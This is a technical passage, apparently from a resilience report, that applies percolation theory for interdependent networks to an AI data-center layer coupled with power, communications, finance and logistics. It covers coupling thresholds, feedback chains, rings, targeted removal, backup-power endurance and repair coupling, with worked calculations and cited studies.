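x₁ = p[1 − q + q·g(x₂)]ⁿ⁻¹

x₂ = 1 − q + q·p·g(x₁)·[1 − q + q·g(x₂)]ⁿ⁻²

Here x is the share of a network's nodes left after removing those that were initially damaged or lost their partners. The function g(x) is the share of the remaining nodes that are connected to the giant component, so the working share of the network is x·g(x).

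In the first equation, a central node must survive the initial damage, which has probability p. For each of the n − 1 outer networks, it must also either not depend on that network, which has probability 1 − q, or depend on a partner there that is connected, which has probability q·g(x₂).

In the second equation, an outer node depends on the center with probability q and doesn't with probability 1 − q. If it does, its partner in the center must have survived the initial damage (p), be connected within the center (g(x₁)) and survive any damage from the other n − 2 outer networks. The node's own network is excluded because, under the no-feedback condition, the partner's link to that network leads back to the same node, so including it would count the same damage twice.

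The theory applies to any type of network whose g is known. Shekhtman and colleagues measured g by simulating a single lattice, and a modeler with a map of data centers could measure it by deleting sites from the map at random. For random networks, g solves g = 1 − e^(−kxg). The table gives the solutions for k = 5.

| Coupling strength q | p_c with one outer network | p_c with four outer networks | Center's working share at the threshold, four outer networks | Share of each outer network working after the center collapses |
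|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 19% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 53% | 0% |

Fragility rises slowly with q at first, then much faster. Up to about q = 0.4, the center withstands almost as much damage as it would alone, because most of the nodes it relies on keep working. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the threshold more than doubles, so an error in estimating q matters most in the middle of the range. For the hypothetical power company in which AI was essential at 4% of substations, q = 0.04 would leave the threshold at 0.20. A modeler who mistakenly set q to 0.8 because 80% of surveyed British finance firms use AI agents would get a threshold of 0.60.

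With k = 5 and four outer networks, the collapse also changes from gradual to abrupt once q passes about 0.60. In the same equations, this critical value falls as outer networks are added, from 0.69 with one to 0.65 with two and 0.53 with ten. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2014) found a similar decline in the critical coupling in *Robustness of a partially interdependent network formed of clustered networks*. Each new infrastructure that exchanged support with an AI layer could therefore push that layer from gradual decline toward sudden failure, even if no dependency became stronger.

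The last column shows that outer networks that depend only partly on the AI layer can keep working after it collapses. At q = 0.7, the AI layer falls from 19% working to nothing at the threshold, while each outer network drops from 38% to 17%. The nodes that never needed AI are still numerous enough to form a giant component, and with k = 5 this holds as long as q is below 0.8. A power grid or payment network with 17% of its nodes working would still be in serious trouble, and the model doesn't account for whether those nodes could meet the demand on them.

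The equations also use the same q in both directions, which suits an AI layer badly because it means data centers need depots as often as depots need data centers. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) provides more general equations, in which every pair of networks can have its own coupling strength in each direction. Those would be the equations to use if measurements of the coupling strengths existed. Making some of the dependencies one-way can change the outcome a great deal.

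Two features of real networks shift the thresholds in opposite directions. The first is clustering, the tendency in many networks for two neighbors of a node to be linked to each other. Links inside these triangles are partly redundant, so they do less to hold a network together, and the threshold rises. For a pair of networks with k = 4 and q = 0.8, the equations of Shao and colleagues give a threshold of about 0.49 without clustering and 0.57 with a clustering coefficient (the probability that two neighbors of a node are linked) of 0.2. The effect grows with the number of networks in a star.

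Connectivity links between networks have the opposite effect. In the model in *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013), a fragment of one network keeps working if it can reach a giant component through another network. In a fully dependent star of five networks with k = 5, the threshold falls from 0.76 to about 0.60 when each outer node has an average of one such link to the center and each central node has an average of one to each outer network. Such links are plausible between data centers and communications networks, which both carry data. They make less sense for power, since a data center cut off from other data centers can't reach them through a substation.

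### Targeted removal

All of these thresholds assume random initial damage, but an attacker would choose targets, and a defender would protect some nodes more than others. *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2010) reuses the existing equations by replacing the attacked network with an equivalent one that has fewer links and suffers random damage of the same size.

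Targeting well-connected data centers can lower the fatal loss only modestly in random networks, because most nodes have a similar number of links. Suppose the chance of losing a data center is proportional to its number of links. For the fully dependent star of five with k = 5, the method of Huang and colleagues then treats the attacked AI layer as a random network with an average degree of about 4.5, and the fatal loss falls from 24% to about 22%.

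In the standard model of a single network with a few extremely well-connected nodes, protecting those nodes works very well. If nodes fail strictly in order from the fewest links to the most, the threshold is zero, so a giant component remains almost to the end. Huang and colleagues applied the same protection to a coupled pair of such networks with an average degree of 4 and found a threshold of about 0.46. Coupling undoes the protection because a well-connected node still fails when its poorly connected, unprotected partner in the other network fails. For example, guarding the largest data centers would do little good if they relied on small, unguarded substations.

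In *Robustness of network of networks under targeted attack*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2013) extended the method to trees and partly coupled stars. The center of a star is more fragile when its well-connected nodes are more likely to fail, when q is larger, and when there are more outer networks. The minimum degree is the same whichever nodes the attacker targets, because at that degree losing any node is enough to cause collapse.

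An attacker could also target nodes with dependency links, since each one takes a partner down with it. Zhou and Bashan (2019), in *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks*, tested this strategy on pairs of random networks with k = 4. It does more immediate damage than random removal, but when q is below about 0.79, the pair can survive a larger attack of this kind than a random one, because the attack destroys links along which the damage would have spread. For example, if q = 0.6 and an attacker removes 20% of one network's nodes, the dependent share of the remaining nodes falls to 50% if all the removed nodes were dependent and rises to 75% if none were. Damage spreads more easily in the second case.

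## Theory: what changes when the central network depends on the others

A single value of q doesn't specify whether the AI layer depends on the networks it supports, or where a chain of dependencies leads after it leaves the AI layer. Both matter, and the literature can be confusing about them because "loop" may refer to any of three arrangements.

- In mutual dependence, two networks each need the other. The AI layer needs the grid, and the grid needs the AI layer.
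- In a ring, three or more networks form a closed circle of dependencies, such as AI, power and communications.
- In feedback, a chain of node dependencies returns to the network where it began, but at a different node. Data center 1 needs substation A, substation A needs data center 2, and data center 2 needs substation B.

Mutual dependence doesn't have to involve feedback. Most of the results so far have assumed a no-feedback condition, under which substation A would need data center 1 and the chain of dependence would close immediately.

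### What the AI layer needs in return

The figures in this subsection are original calculations from the standard equations, not published results. They assume random networks with k = 5, full coupling and matched nodes. Matching means that a data center, a substation, an exchange, a bank and a depot form a fixed group, and every dependency stays inside the group.

Suppose the AI layer supports the other four networks but does not depend on them. A random loss leaves a share p of the layer's nodes.

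1. The AI layer breaks up as a single network would. Its working share A solves A = p(1 − e^(−5A)).
2. An outer node stops if its data center has stopped, which leaves a share A of each outer network. Some of those nodes then lose their connection, so the working share B solves B = A(1 − e^(−5B)).
3. Step 2 is the single-network equation with A in place of p. B therefore shrinks to zero when A falls to 1/5, or 0.2.
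4. Putting A = 0.2 into step 1 gives p = 0.2/(1 − e⁻¹) = 0.2/0.632 = 0.316.

The outer networks fail smoothly at p ≈ 0.32, after the AI layer has lost 68% of its nodes. The AI layer lasts until p = 0.20.

If the AI layer also needs power, step 1 becomes the equation for a mutually dependent pair, P = p(1 − e^(−5P))², and the collapse is abrupt, at p = 0.49. Each additional network the AI layer needs adds another factor of (1 − e^(−5P)), as in the loopless formula from *Robustness of a Network of Networks*. Any network the AI layer doesn't need still follows step 2, with P in place of A.

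| Networks the AI layer needs | Threshold p_c for the outer networks | Fatal loss in the AI layer | AI layer working at the threshold | Networks it doesn't need, working at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| Power | 0.49 | 51% | 25% | 10% |
| Power and communications | 0.62 | 38% | 38% | 29% |
| Power, communications and finance | 0.70 | 30% | 47% | 41% |
| All four | 0.764 | 24% | 53% | – |

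If the AI layer depends on even one of the infrastructures that depend on it, every network collapses abruptly. When it depends only on power, the AI and power networks drop together from 25% working to nothing. Finance drops from 10% to nothing at the same moment, even though the AI layer does not depend on it.

Far from the threshold, making the AI layer depend on power alone does little extra damage. After a loss of 25% of the data centers, 71% of finance still works if the AI layer depends on none of the other networks, and 68% if it depends on power, but nothing works if it depends on all four networks.

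The return dependency can also be partial. Suppose every substation needs AI but only some data centers need the grid, because the rest have their own supply. When 20% of data centers need the grid, its threshold rises only from 0.32 to 0.36 and its collapse stays smooth. Parshani and colleagues found that the collapse of such pairs becomes abrupt above about 21%.

Reversing a dependency changes where dangerous damage can start. If the AI layer needs the grid and the grid doesn't need AI, damage to data centers never reaches the substations, but damage to the substations still reaches finance through the AI layer. Finance breaks up when the AI layer's working share falls to 0.2, which happens when the grid's working share falls to 0.316. The grid falls to that share when the fraction of substations left after the initial damage is p = 0.316/(1 − e^(−1.58)) ≈ 0.40. Finance therefore declines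 smoothly and breaks up after a loss of 60% of the substations. With mutual dependence at both steps, the same line of three networks would collapse abruptly after a loss of 38%.

In contrast to these comparisons, *Robustness of Bidirectional Interdependent Networks* (2016) finds that mutual dependencies are safer than one-way ones in a model where a node can have several supporting nodes and survive the loss of one. Suppose that node Y depends on node X, node Z depends on Y, and X fails. If every dependency is mutual, Z also supports Y, so Y survives and the failure stops after one stage. With one-way dependencies, Y may have only X to rely on, and the failure can spread through many stages.

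The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different changes. Removing the AI layer's need for power makes the system safer, whereas redirecting that need to a substation that relies on another data center introduces feedback and makes the system more dangerous.

### Chains that lead to a different node

With feedback, a data center can work only if every node along its chain does.

For two fully coupled random networks that suffer the same initial damage, the working share with feedback solves

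P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) × P

The extra P is the chance that a node's partner works. If the working share P is above zero, dividing both sides by P leaves 1 = p(1 − e^(−kP)). This equation has no solution, because p is at most 1 and the term in brackets is always less than 1. P must therefore be 0, however many connectivity links the nodes have.

The length of the chains explains why. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, point out that if each node has a dependency with probability q, the probability of a chain of length l falls as q^l when q is small. A node's chain passes through q/(1 − q) other nodes on average, which is one node at q = 0.5, nine at q = 0.9 and 99 at q = 0.99. As q approaches 1, chains as long as the system itself appear.

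Even an undamaged random network with k = 5 has 0.7% of its nodes outside the giant component. A chain of 100 nodes has about an even chance of containing none of them, and a chain of 1,000 has less than one chance in a thousand. If every node starts out connected, the networks can work until the first failure, which then spreads along a chain that may include much of the system. The loss of these nodes disconnects nodes on other chains. Accordingly, Gao and colleagues find in their 2013 theory of general networks of networks that both networks collapse after the loss of a single node, whatever their average degree.

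Partial coupling cuts the chains short. Gao and colleagues solve the case in which each network depends on m others with coupling strength q, and the same random damage hits every network. With feedback, the threshold for random networks is

p_c = 1/[k(1 − q)^m]

A node depends on none of the m other networks with probability (1 − q)^m. When hardly anything still works, a node with any dependency has almost certainly lost its support, so only these independent nodes can hold the network together. They can do this if kp(1 − q)^m is above 1. *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (2016) reports a similar result for dependencies inside a single network, where the share of nodes without any dependency determines the threshold for a smooth collapse.

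Setting p_c = 1 gives the strongest coupling at which the system can work at all:

q_max = 1 − (1/k)^(1/m)

If all five networks depend on one another, then m = 4. With k = 5, (1/5)^(1/4) is about 0.67, so q_max is about 0.33. If more than a third of the nodes in each network depend on each of the others, no network works, even before the first failure. At that limit, 20% of the nodes are independent, which is the smallest share that can form a giant component when k = 5.

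The no-feedback condition allows stronger coupling, but the advantage shrinks as m grows. The no-feedback figures below are new calculations for k = 5, using the equations of Gao and colleagues.

| Number of networks each one depends on (m) | q_max without feedback | q_max with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The paper's own example has k = 8 and m = 3, for which the limit is 0.50 with feedback and 0.546 without.

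Comparing thresholds alone can miss most of the harm that feedback does. At k = 5, m = 4 and q = 0.3, the threshold is 0.83 with or without feedback, and the collapse is smooth in both cases. But before any damage, 89% of each network works without feedback and only 32% works with it.

### Feedback in a star

An AI layer in the center of a star has four dependencies, and each outer network has only one. The formula for m doesn't cover this case, but Bashan and colleagues give equations for a star with feedback. They damage every network. Confining the damage to the center, with four outer networks and k = 5, gives these thresholds for the AI layer:

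| Coupling strength q | p_c without feedback | p_c with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | No working AI layer |

At weak coupling, feedback hardly matters because most chains end after a step or two. At q = 0.5, losing 27% of the data centers is fatal with feedback, compared with 75% without it. Feedback also leaves only 61% of the AI layer working before any damage, compared with 98% without it. Above q ≈ 0.54, the AI layer with feedback collapses even before any damage.

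This effect is large enough that the wiring between networks matters as much as the coupling strength. If two AI layers both had q = 0.5 and the same number of data centers and links, one could still survive almost three times as much damage as the other. To distinguish them, a survey would have to record which data center each site needs and which sites that data center needs, as well as the share of sites that need AI.

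Extra connectivity links between the networks don't remove the problem. *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) covers two networks whose nodes also have ordinary links to the other network. In one case, nodes have an average of five links within their own network and 0.5 to the other, and all of network B depends on A. If 80% of A also depends on B, their equations give an abrupt collapse after a loss of 6% of A (p ≈ 0.94). A calculation for the same networks without feedback puts the threshold at a loss of about 57% (p ≈ 0.43).

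That example collapses abruptly, so feedback doesn't always produce a smooth collapse. Gao and colleagues find only smooth collapses in random networks that all have the same number of dependencies. When every node has exactly k connectivity links, they find that the collapse is abrupt at strong coupling and smooth at weak coupling.

*Feedback percolation on complex networks* (Jang, Bianconi and Min, 2026) uses "feedback" in a different sense. Its feedback operates within one network, where the chance that a connectivity link is active depends on the size of the giant component one step earlier. No chain of dependencies leads to a different node, so the paper doesn't test the results above.

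If the chance that a link is active is p times the size of the giant component, the model yields the same equation as two mutually dependent networks, and therefore the same abrupt collapse. Jang and colleagues caution that the two processes are not equivalent. Still, the result suggests that an AI layer could collapse abruptly even if it depended on no other infrastructure, provided it managed its own data links and did so less well as it shrank. Under other rules, in which a large giant component suppresses links, the component's size can swing between two values or vary chaotically.

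### Rings of three or more networks

In the simplest ring, dependencies run one way, so each network needs the next and the last needs the first. *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks* (Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin, 2015) uses such a ring to represent infrastructure across several cities. For a ring of ordinary random networks, it takes the threshold p_c = 1/[k(1 − q)] from Gao and colleagues. This threshold is the feedback formula with m = 1. The ring can't survive if q is above 1 − 1/k, or 0.80 for k = 5, however many networks it has.

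Their model also restricts each dependency to nodes in the same city, since a communication tower probably gets its power locally. This doesn't change the limit on q. A city has many towers and power stations, so a chain of dependencies can go around the ring repeatedly without leaving the city or returning to its first tower.

In a ring with mutual dependencies, each network depends on its two neighbors, so m = 2. If every pair of networks obeys the no-feedback condition, Gao and colleagues give the working share as

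P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) × [(1 − q + √((1 − q)² + 4qP))/2]^m

The formula doesn't include the number of networks, n, whereas in the loopless case each added network makes the system more fragile. The number doesn't matter here because a chain with random partners almost never reaches the same node twice in a large system. Three laps around a ring of four networks pass through 12 different nodes, just as one lap around a ring of 12 would. Gao and colleagues simulated six networks with m = 2 and 12 networks with m = 3, and the results agreed with the formula.

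Adding another infrastructure to a ring would therefore not change the threshold, as long as each network still had two neighbors. Giving an existing network another neighbor would be worse, because for k = 5 the limit on q falls from 0.86 to 0.47 when m rises from two to three.

At q = 1 and m = 2, the square of the term in square brackets equals P. The equation is then the same as for two fully coupled networks with feedback, so again nothing works. This happens even though every pair of networks obeys the no-feedback condition, because the condition doesn't prevent feedback around a ring of networks. For example, data center 1 and substation A can be paired, meaning that they depend on each other, and substation A can be paired with exchange X, but exchange X may be paired with data center 2 instead of data center 1.

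*Percolation in networks of networks with random matching of nodes in different layers* (Bianconi and Dorogovtsev, 2014) reaches the same conclusion by pairing the nodes of neighboring networks at random and counting how many laps of the ring a chain of paired nodes makes before it returns to its starting node. With N nodes in each network, the chain is equally likely to close after any number of laps from one to N. If N is 1,000, it takes about 500 laps on average, and only 1% of chains close within ten. In a ring of three networks, 500 laps pass through 1,500 nodes, all of which must be connected for any of them to work. As the networks grow, the share of nodes on short chains goes to zero, and the ring has no working component.

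In both papers, a weakly coupled two-way ring fails smoothly at 1/[k(1 − q)²], but they differ on when the collapse becomes abrupt. Bianconi and Dorogovtsev put the change at q = 0.25 for any average degree, whereas the formula of Gao and colleagues gives q = 0.42 for k = 5. The values differ because Gao and colleagues give every node in a chain its own chance of being hit by the initial damage, while Bianconi and Dorogovtsev's equation includes that chance only once per chain.

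### When dependencies return to the matching node

The result for rings depends on the assumption that nodes are paired at random. Bianconi, Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2014), in *Mutually connected component of network of networks with replica nodes*, consider networks in which each node has one counterpart, or replica, in every other network and can depend only on its replicas. They prove that connecting the networks in a ring then makes no difference, and that only the number of networks and the structure of each one matter.

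In a star or a line, one failure already stops a whole group of five matched nodes, so adding a dependency between the group's exchange and its substation changes nothing. The same holds if all five nodes depend on one another directly. When the initial damage hits one network, a fully coupled ring of five networks therefore has the same threshold as a star of five (0.764 for k = 5).

The equations of Bianconi and colleagues also allow for initial damage in every network. If each node survives that damage with probability p, a group of five escapes it with probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ = 0.764 gives p ≈ 0.948, so independently losing a random 5% or slightly more of the nodes in each network would make the system collapse. Matching removes the long chains, but the system is still fragile because all five nodes in a group have to work at once.

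The proof covers random networks with any distribution of links. Bianconi and colleagues also argue that the conclusion should hold for other structures, because rearranging dependencies inside a group doesn't change which nodes belong to it.

### Communications that also depend on power

The distinction matters for an AI layer because communications equipment needs electricity. If AI and power depend on each other, AI and communications depend on each other, and communications also depends on power, the three networks form a ring.

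With full coupling and k = 5, the outcome depends on which substation supplies the exchange. If one substation supplies both a data center and the exchange that the data center uses, the nodes match, and the extra dependency leaves the threshold for damage to the AI layer at 0.62. If a randomly chosen substation supplies the exchange, the system has no working component.

Partial coupling makes the contrast less extreme. These thresholds are new calculations for k = 5 and q = 0.5, with equal random damage to all three networks and no feedback within any pair. When exchanges don't need substations, the AI layer fails at p ≈ 0.53. When exchanges do need substations and the pairing is random, all three networks fail at about 0.74. The tolerable loss falls from 47% to 26%, and the collapse changes from smooth to abrupt.

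Real wiring probably lies between the two extremes. A data center and a nearby exchange may well share a substation, but long data routes pass through exchanges in other places. The models also pair nodes one to one, whereas a real substation supplies many sites. The matching-node result therefore leaves out the fact that one substation's failure can stop many sites at once. The theory gives operators no general reason to put a data center and its exchange on the same substation, but it does give them a reason to trace which substation powers each exchange and whether that substation relies on the same data center or a different one.

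Few studies have examined how often real infrastructures have such chains. *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (Mahabadi, Varga and Dolan, 2021) reviewed 31 papers that applied percolation theory to interdependent infrastructure. Only two built their networks from real data, one included feedback and one had a ring of networks. The paper with feedback modeled roads and sewers, where several sewer lines can run under one road and the failure of any of them can close it. According to Mahabadi and colleagues, that paper didn't explain how feedback affected robustness.

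## Theory and records: backup power, batteries and time to respond

The thresholds so far leave out grace periods. A data center with 12 hours of stored fuel keeps running through a one-hour grid failure, so its dependence on the grid matters only if an outage lasts longer than the fuel.

### Effective coupling

As a first approximation, the effective coupling strength is q times the chance that an outage outlasts the buffer. If q = 0.30 and buffers outlast half of all outages, the effective coupling is 0.15. For five random networks that all depend on one another (k = 5, m = 4), the feedback formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 0.83 at q = 0.30 and 0.38 at q = 0.15. The buffers therefore raise the fatal random loss from 17% to 62%.

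The basic models treat backup as all or nothing, so a server with emergency power counts as independent. *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (2015) instead gives a node whose partner is down a probability r_d dt of failing in each short interval dt, so its chance of failing during an outage of length T is 1 − e^(−r_d T). An internal fault lasts 100 time units in the simulations, and an r_d of about 0.007 would give the dependent node even odds of surviving it. This random delay suits a generator that might break down at any moment better than a fuel tank, which runs out at a predictable time.

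The approximation works well if sites differ in how much backup they have. If half of the dependent sites can last through a given outage, then 15% of nodes actually depend on a partner. But if all sites have the same backup and outages vary in length, the coupling is zero in a short outage and 0.30 in a long one, so the average fits neither case. After a random loss of 30% of every network, the averaged model would leave 44% of each network working, whereas the actual share would be 68% after a short outage and zero after a long one.

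Coupling can also rise during a single outage, as backups run out. Because operators don't publish how much backup they have, *SPARC* assumes in one test that half of facilities have only batteries, a quarter have 12 hours of fuel and a quarter 48 hours. The table applies that mix to every dependency in the five-network example, assuming that all the backups start to drain together and that each cascade ends before the next group runs out.

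| Time since support was lost | Effective q | Threshold p_c | Fatal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 15 minutes to 12 hours | 0.15 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 12 to 48 hours | 0.225 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Over 48 hours | 0.30 | 0.83 | 17% |

A system that had lost half its nodes would keep a giant component for the first 12 hours and then collapse, even without further outside damage.

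### When buffers run out together

If every site has the same amount of backup power, the sites that lose grid power all go offline at the same time. *SPARC* simulates a split of the European grid in which only the largest fragment keeps power, and counts how many exchange sites (one Internet exchange in one building) go offline. If every facility has 12 hours of fuel, no exchange site goes offline in the first 12 hours, but 51.7% do after that. If half of the facilities have only batteries, a two-hour outage takes 25.8% of exchange sites offline. If a quarter of the facilities have 48 hours of fuel instead of 12, a 16-hour outage takes 38.6% offline.

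The 12-hour figure comes from the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers. It requires 12 hours of fuel at all four of its tiers, and the higher tiers add spare equipment rather than more fuel. A common minimum protects weak sites, but if many operators build to exactly that minimum, it also makes their sites fail at the same time.

Among eight grid events with official investigations, *SPARC* finds four that left some customers without power for more than 12 hours: Italy in 2003, Texas in 2021, Ukraine from 2022 and the Iberian blackout of 2025. The 2006 split of the continental grid, by contrast, was over in less than two hours. Four out of eight happens to match the one-half in the worked example, but these events were exceptional, so applying that fraction to ordinary power cuts would be a mistake.

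A site can outlast its fuel tank if trucks can reach it with more fuel. Deliveries require passable roads, an open depot, and a way to order and pay. A supplier may also have promised the same trucks to many customers, who would all call at once in a regional outage. A long outage can therefore add to the networks that the AI layer needs. With full coupling and matched nodes, the AI layer's fatal loss was 38% when it needed power and communications, and 24% when it also needed finance and logistics. Stored fuel keeps q low at first, but m can grow as the fuel runs down.

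### How long backup lasts and how often it fails

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries a data center's load until its generators start. The generators then run on stored fuel. The endurance figures below are mostly requirements or operators' statements, so they show how long backup should last. The first four come from *SPARC*, and the last comes from *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*, published by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

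| Backup | Endurance |
|---|---|
| Diesel rotary UPS, which has no batteries | 10–30 seconds |
| Battery UPS | 5–10 minutes, 15 at worst |
| Fuel, Uptime Institute minimum | 12 hours |
| Fuel, the most that one very large operator states | 48 hours |
| Backup that the US Army, Navy and Air Force require | 1–2 weeks |

Backup generators often fail before they run out of fuel. Using large data sets on diesel generators of the kind common at military sites, NREL found that a well-maintained generator has an 80% chance of running for two weeks, while a poorly maintained one has an 80% chance of running for 12 hours. If the poorly maintained generator failed at a constant rate, it would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of running long enough to use a 48-hour supply of fuel.

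A generator has to be available when the outage begins, start and take the load, and keep running. Marqusee and Jenket (2020), in *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, measured these steps separately and found that the results could differ more than tenfold depending on the level of maintenance. The effective coupling should include these failures too. In the earlier example, half of all outages outlast the fuel. If the backup also fails in 20% of the shorter ones, the dependency matters in 60% of outages, the effective coupling rises from 0.15 to 0.18, and the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.44.

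Spare generators in each building give limited protection when many buildings have to work at once. Two well-maintained generators, either of which can carry a building, have a 96% chance of powering it for two weeks if they fail independently, but ten such buildings have only a 66% chance of all staying on. *Impact of emergency diesel generator reliability on microgrids and building-tied systems* concludes that even two generators per building cannot provide the reliability needed for an outage of several days. Generators that share their load through a local microgrid had at least a 93% chance of powering every building for two weeks. Similarly, in an abstract model in *Resource dependency and survivability in complex networks* (2020), networks survive far longer when nodes can pass surplus resources to their neighbors. However, sharing generators this way makes every building depend on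 the microgrid.

Industry surveys confirm that backup equipment is a weak point. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that power is still the leading cause of data-center outages with a significant impact, and that failures of UPS systems, generators and transfer switches (which move the load between power sources) dominate. Because this evidence leaves out the times when the equipment worked, it doesn't give the chance that backup fails when a site needs it. Backup batteries can also start fires. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) calls lithium-ion UPS batteries a clear contributor to a gradual rise in major data-center fires, although the number of new facilities may explain part of the rise.

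Not every site needs long-lasting backup for the network to benefit. In the model of *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (2016), a fragment cut off from the giant component keeps working if it contains at least one reinforced node. Let ρ be the share of reinforced nodes, chosen at random in each of two fully coupled random networks. The two-network equation becomes

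P = p[1 − (1 − ρ)e^(−kP)]²

A node is now cut off only if it has no working neighbor and is not reinforced. Setting the derivative of p to zero, as in the case without reinforcement, shows that the abrupt collapse disappears once ρ exceeds 1 − √e/2, or about 17.6%, at any average degree. With k = 4 and 18% of nodes reinforced, 45% of each network still works after a 40% loss that would destroy an unreinforced pair. For an AI layer, a reinforced node might be a data center that can serve nearby customers on its own. It would have to keep running for the whole outage, and its customers would need power too.

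A service lasts only as long as its shortest-lived essential part. If a data center has fuel for 12 hours but the mobile base stations that connect its users have batteries for four, those users lose the AI after four hours. A control room with two days of fuel can lose its view of the grid when the batteries in the communications equipment at remote substations run out. A payment system needs the bank's computers, the network and the shop's terminal to work together, unless the shop can accept payments offline and settle them later. A modeler who used the data center's 12 hours for all of these would set q too low.

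Manual operation is also a buffer, and it may run out slowly. Imagine a depot that can dispatch 60% of its normal volume by hand and has spare room for two days' worth of goods. If goods keep arriving at the normal rate, it fills up after five days. Staff also lose practice. Suppose 30% of depots would stop without AI unless their staff stepped in. If 90% of those depots could switch to manual operation just after a drill, the effective q would be 0.03. If only half could do so some years later, it would be 0.15, even though no depot had installed more AI. These numbers are hypothetical, but there is a similar pattern in generators. NREL finds that generators which also run for other purposes are more reliable than those kept only for emergencies, because they operate more often.

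### Repairs that depend on other networks

Grace periods give time for repairs, but the repairs may need the networks that have failed. In *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020), a preprint of Danziger and Barabási's 2022 paper, a failure in one network slows repairs in another but doesn't bring it down.

They argue that the evidence for this kind of dependence is much better than for the domino-like kind. Communications failures rarely cause power failures, and in Italy in 2003, the standard example of a two-way cascade, they say that failed communications hampered the operators and prolonged the recovery. Valdez and colleagues make a stronger claim about control systems, saying that their failures have often played a crucial part in the development of major blackouts. The two positions are closer than they seem, because losing control can make a blackout worse without having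 started it.

To measure recovery, Danziger and Barabási collected records of over 5 million power outages from the live maps of US utilities in 2019. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time, but in the largest events it fell well below that proportion. A shortage of crews could explain some of this, so they looked at the effect of flooded roads during Tropical Depression Imelda, which flooded parts of the Houston area that September. Within 5 km of a flooded road, 40% of outages lasted more than 10 hours, compared with fewer than 5% of those over 30 km away.

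A general shortage of crews would have slowed repairs everywhere, so the contrast is good evidence that local conditions mattered. The flooded roads may not be the only cause, since floodwater may also have made nearby power equipment harder to fix. Either way, the same backup protects a site less in a flood. For sites with 10 hours of backup and q = 0.30, the effective coupling would be below 0.015 far from the flooded roads and 0.12 close to them.

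The model makes the repair rate depend on y, the working share of the support network near the failure:

repair rate = r₀[1 − α(1 − y)]

Here r₀ is the normal repair rate and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much repairs rely on the other network. Danziger and Barabási found that only α = 1 reproduced the shape of the slowdown in large events. For two random networks with k = 5, α = 1 and a normal repair rate ten times the damage rate, their equation implies that about 10.1% of nodes are out of order at any time, compared with 9.1% without the coupling. An operator would therefore hardly notice the coupling in ordinary conditions. But if a disaster disabled more than about 79% of both networks, they would enter what Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22" phase, in which neither network recovers because repairs to each depend on the other.

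The model leaves out crews, generators and fuel from outside the region, any of which could break the deadlock. If utilities used an AI layer to dispatch repair crews, years of routine repairs might not reveal that the crews couldn't work without it.

Simulations suggest that the order of repairs can affect how quickly power returns, though not in every storm. *Strengthening Infrastructure Resilience to Hurricanes* (2024) compares a repair order based on distance with one based on traffic lights. At the lower wind speed, 75% of people had power again after 90 hours with the distance-based order and after 74 hours with the order based on traffic lights. At 115 miles per hour, both took 305 hours, because several transmission lines had failed and cut the link to the generator, so better traffic could not help much.

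*Resilient Mobile Energy Storage Resources Based Distribution Network Restoration* (2024) models the use of five truck-sized batteries, which can each run at full power for about an hour and a half, and drones that restore phone coverage. Putting communications and transport facilities first improved phone coverage and the final restoration of power, but the gain in power was small because the batteries had enough capacity to serve those facilities anyway.

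*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015) models repairs that start at the edge of the part that still works, where crews can bring in equipment over working roads. Valdez and colleagues report that the whole system recovers if the chance of repairing each pair of nodes on that edge is high enough.

### The plateau before collapse

Near the threshold, a cascade passes through a slow stage called the plateau, shown in the first section's table. Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* using the mathematics of births and deaths. A failed node's "offspring" are the nodes that fail because of it in the next round. At the threshold, the average number of offspring is one, so failures neither multiply nor die away quickly.

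Chance then decides the outcome. The cascade may die out, in which case the system survives. If it lasts long enough, the accumulated losses make the networks more fragile, and the average number of offspring rises to about

1 + CM/N

where M is the number of nodes lost during the plateau, N is the size of each network and C is a constant. Dilmoney and colleagues use C = 2.5, which they chose partly because it fitted their simulations. An epidemic does the opposite, since it runs out of people to infect as it spreads.

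Their formula for the chance of collapse depends on the cube of the initial number of failures, divided by the network size N. With N = 100,000 and a system exactly at the threshold, 10 further failures have a 23% chance of destroying it, 20 have a 45% chance and 50 have a 91% chance. The plateau's length grows as the cube root of N, so it lasts 10 times as many rounds in a network 1,000 times as large.

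The same equation shows that operators who intervene early need to prevent a smaller share of new failures. After 1% of the nodes have failed during the plateau, each failure causes 1.025 others on average, and preventing 2.4% of new failures would bring that average back to one. After 4% have failed, operators would need to prevent 9%. They might do this by refueling a few generators, reconnecting fragments or switching some sites to manual control.

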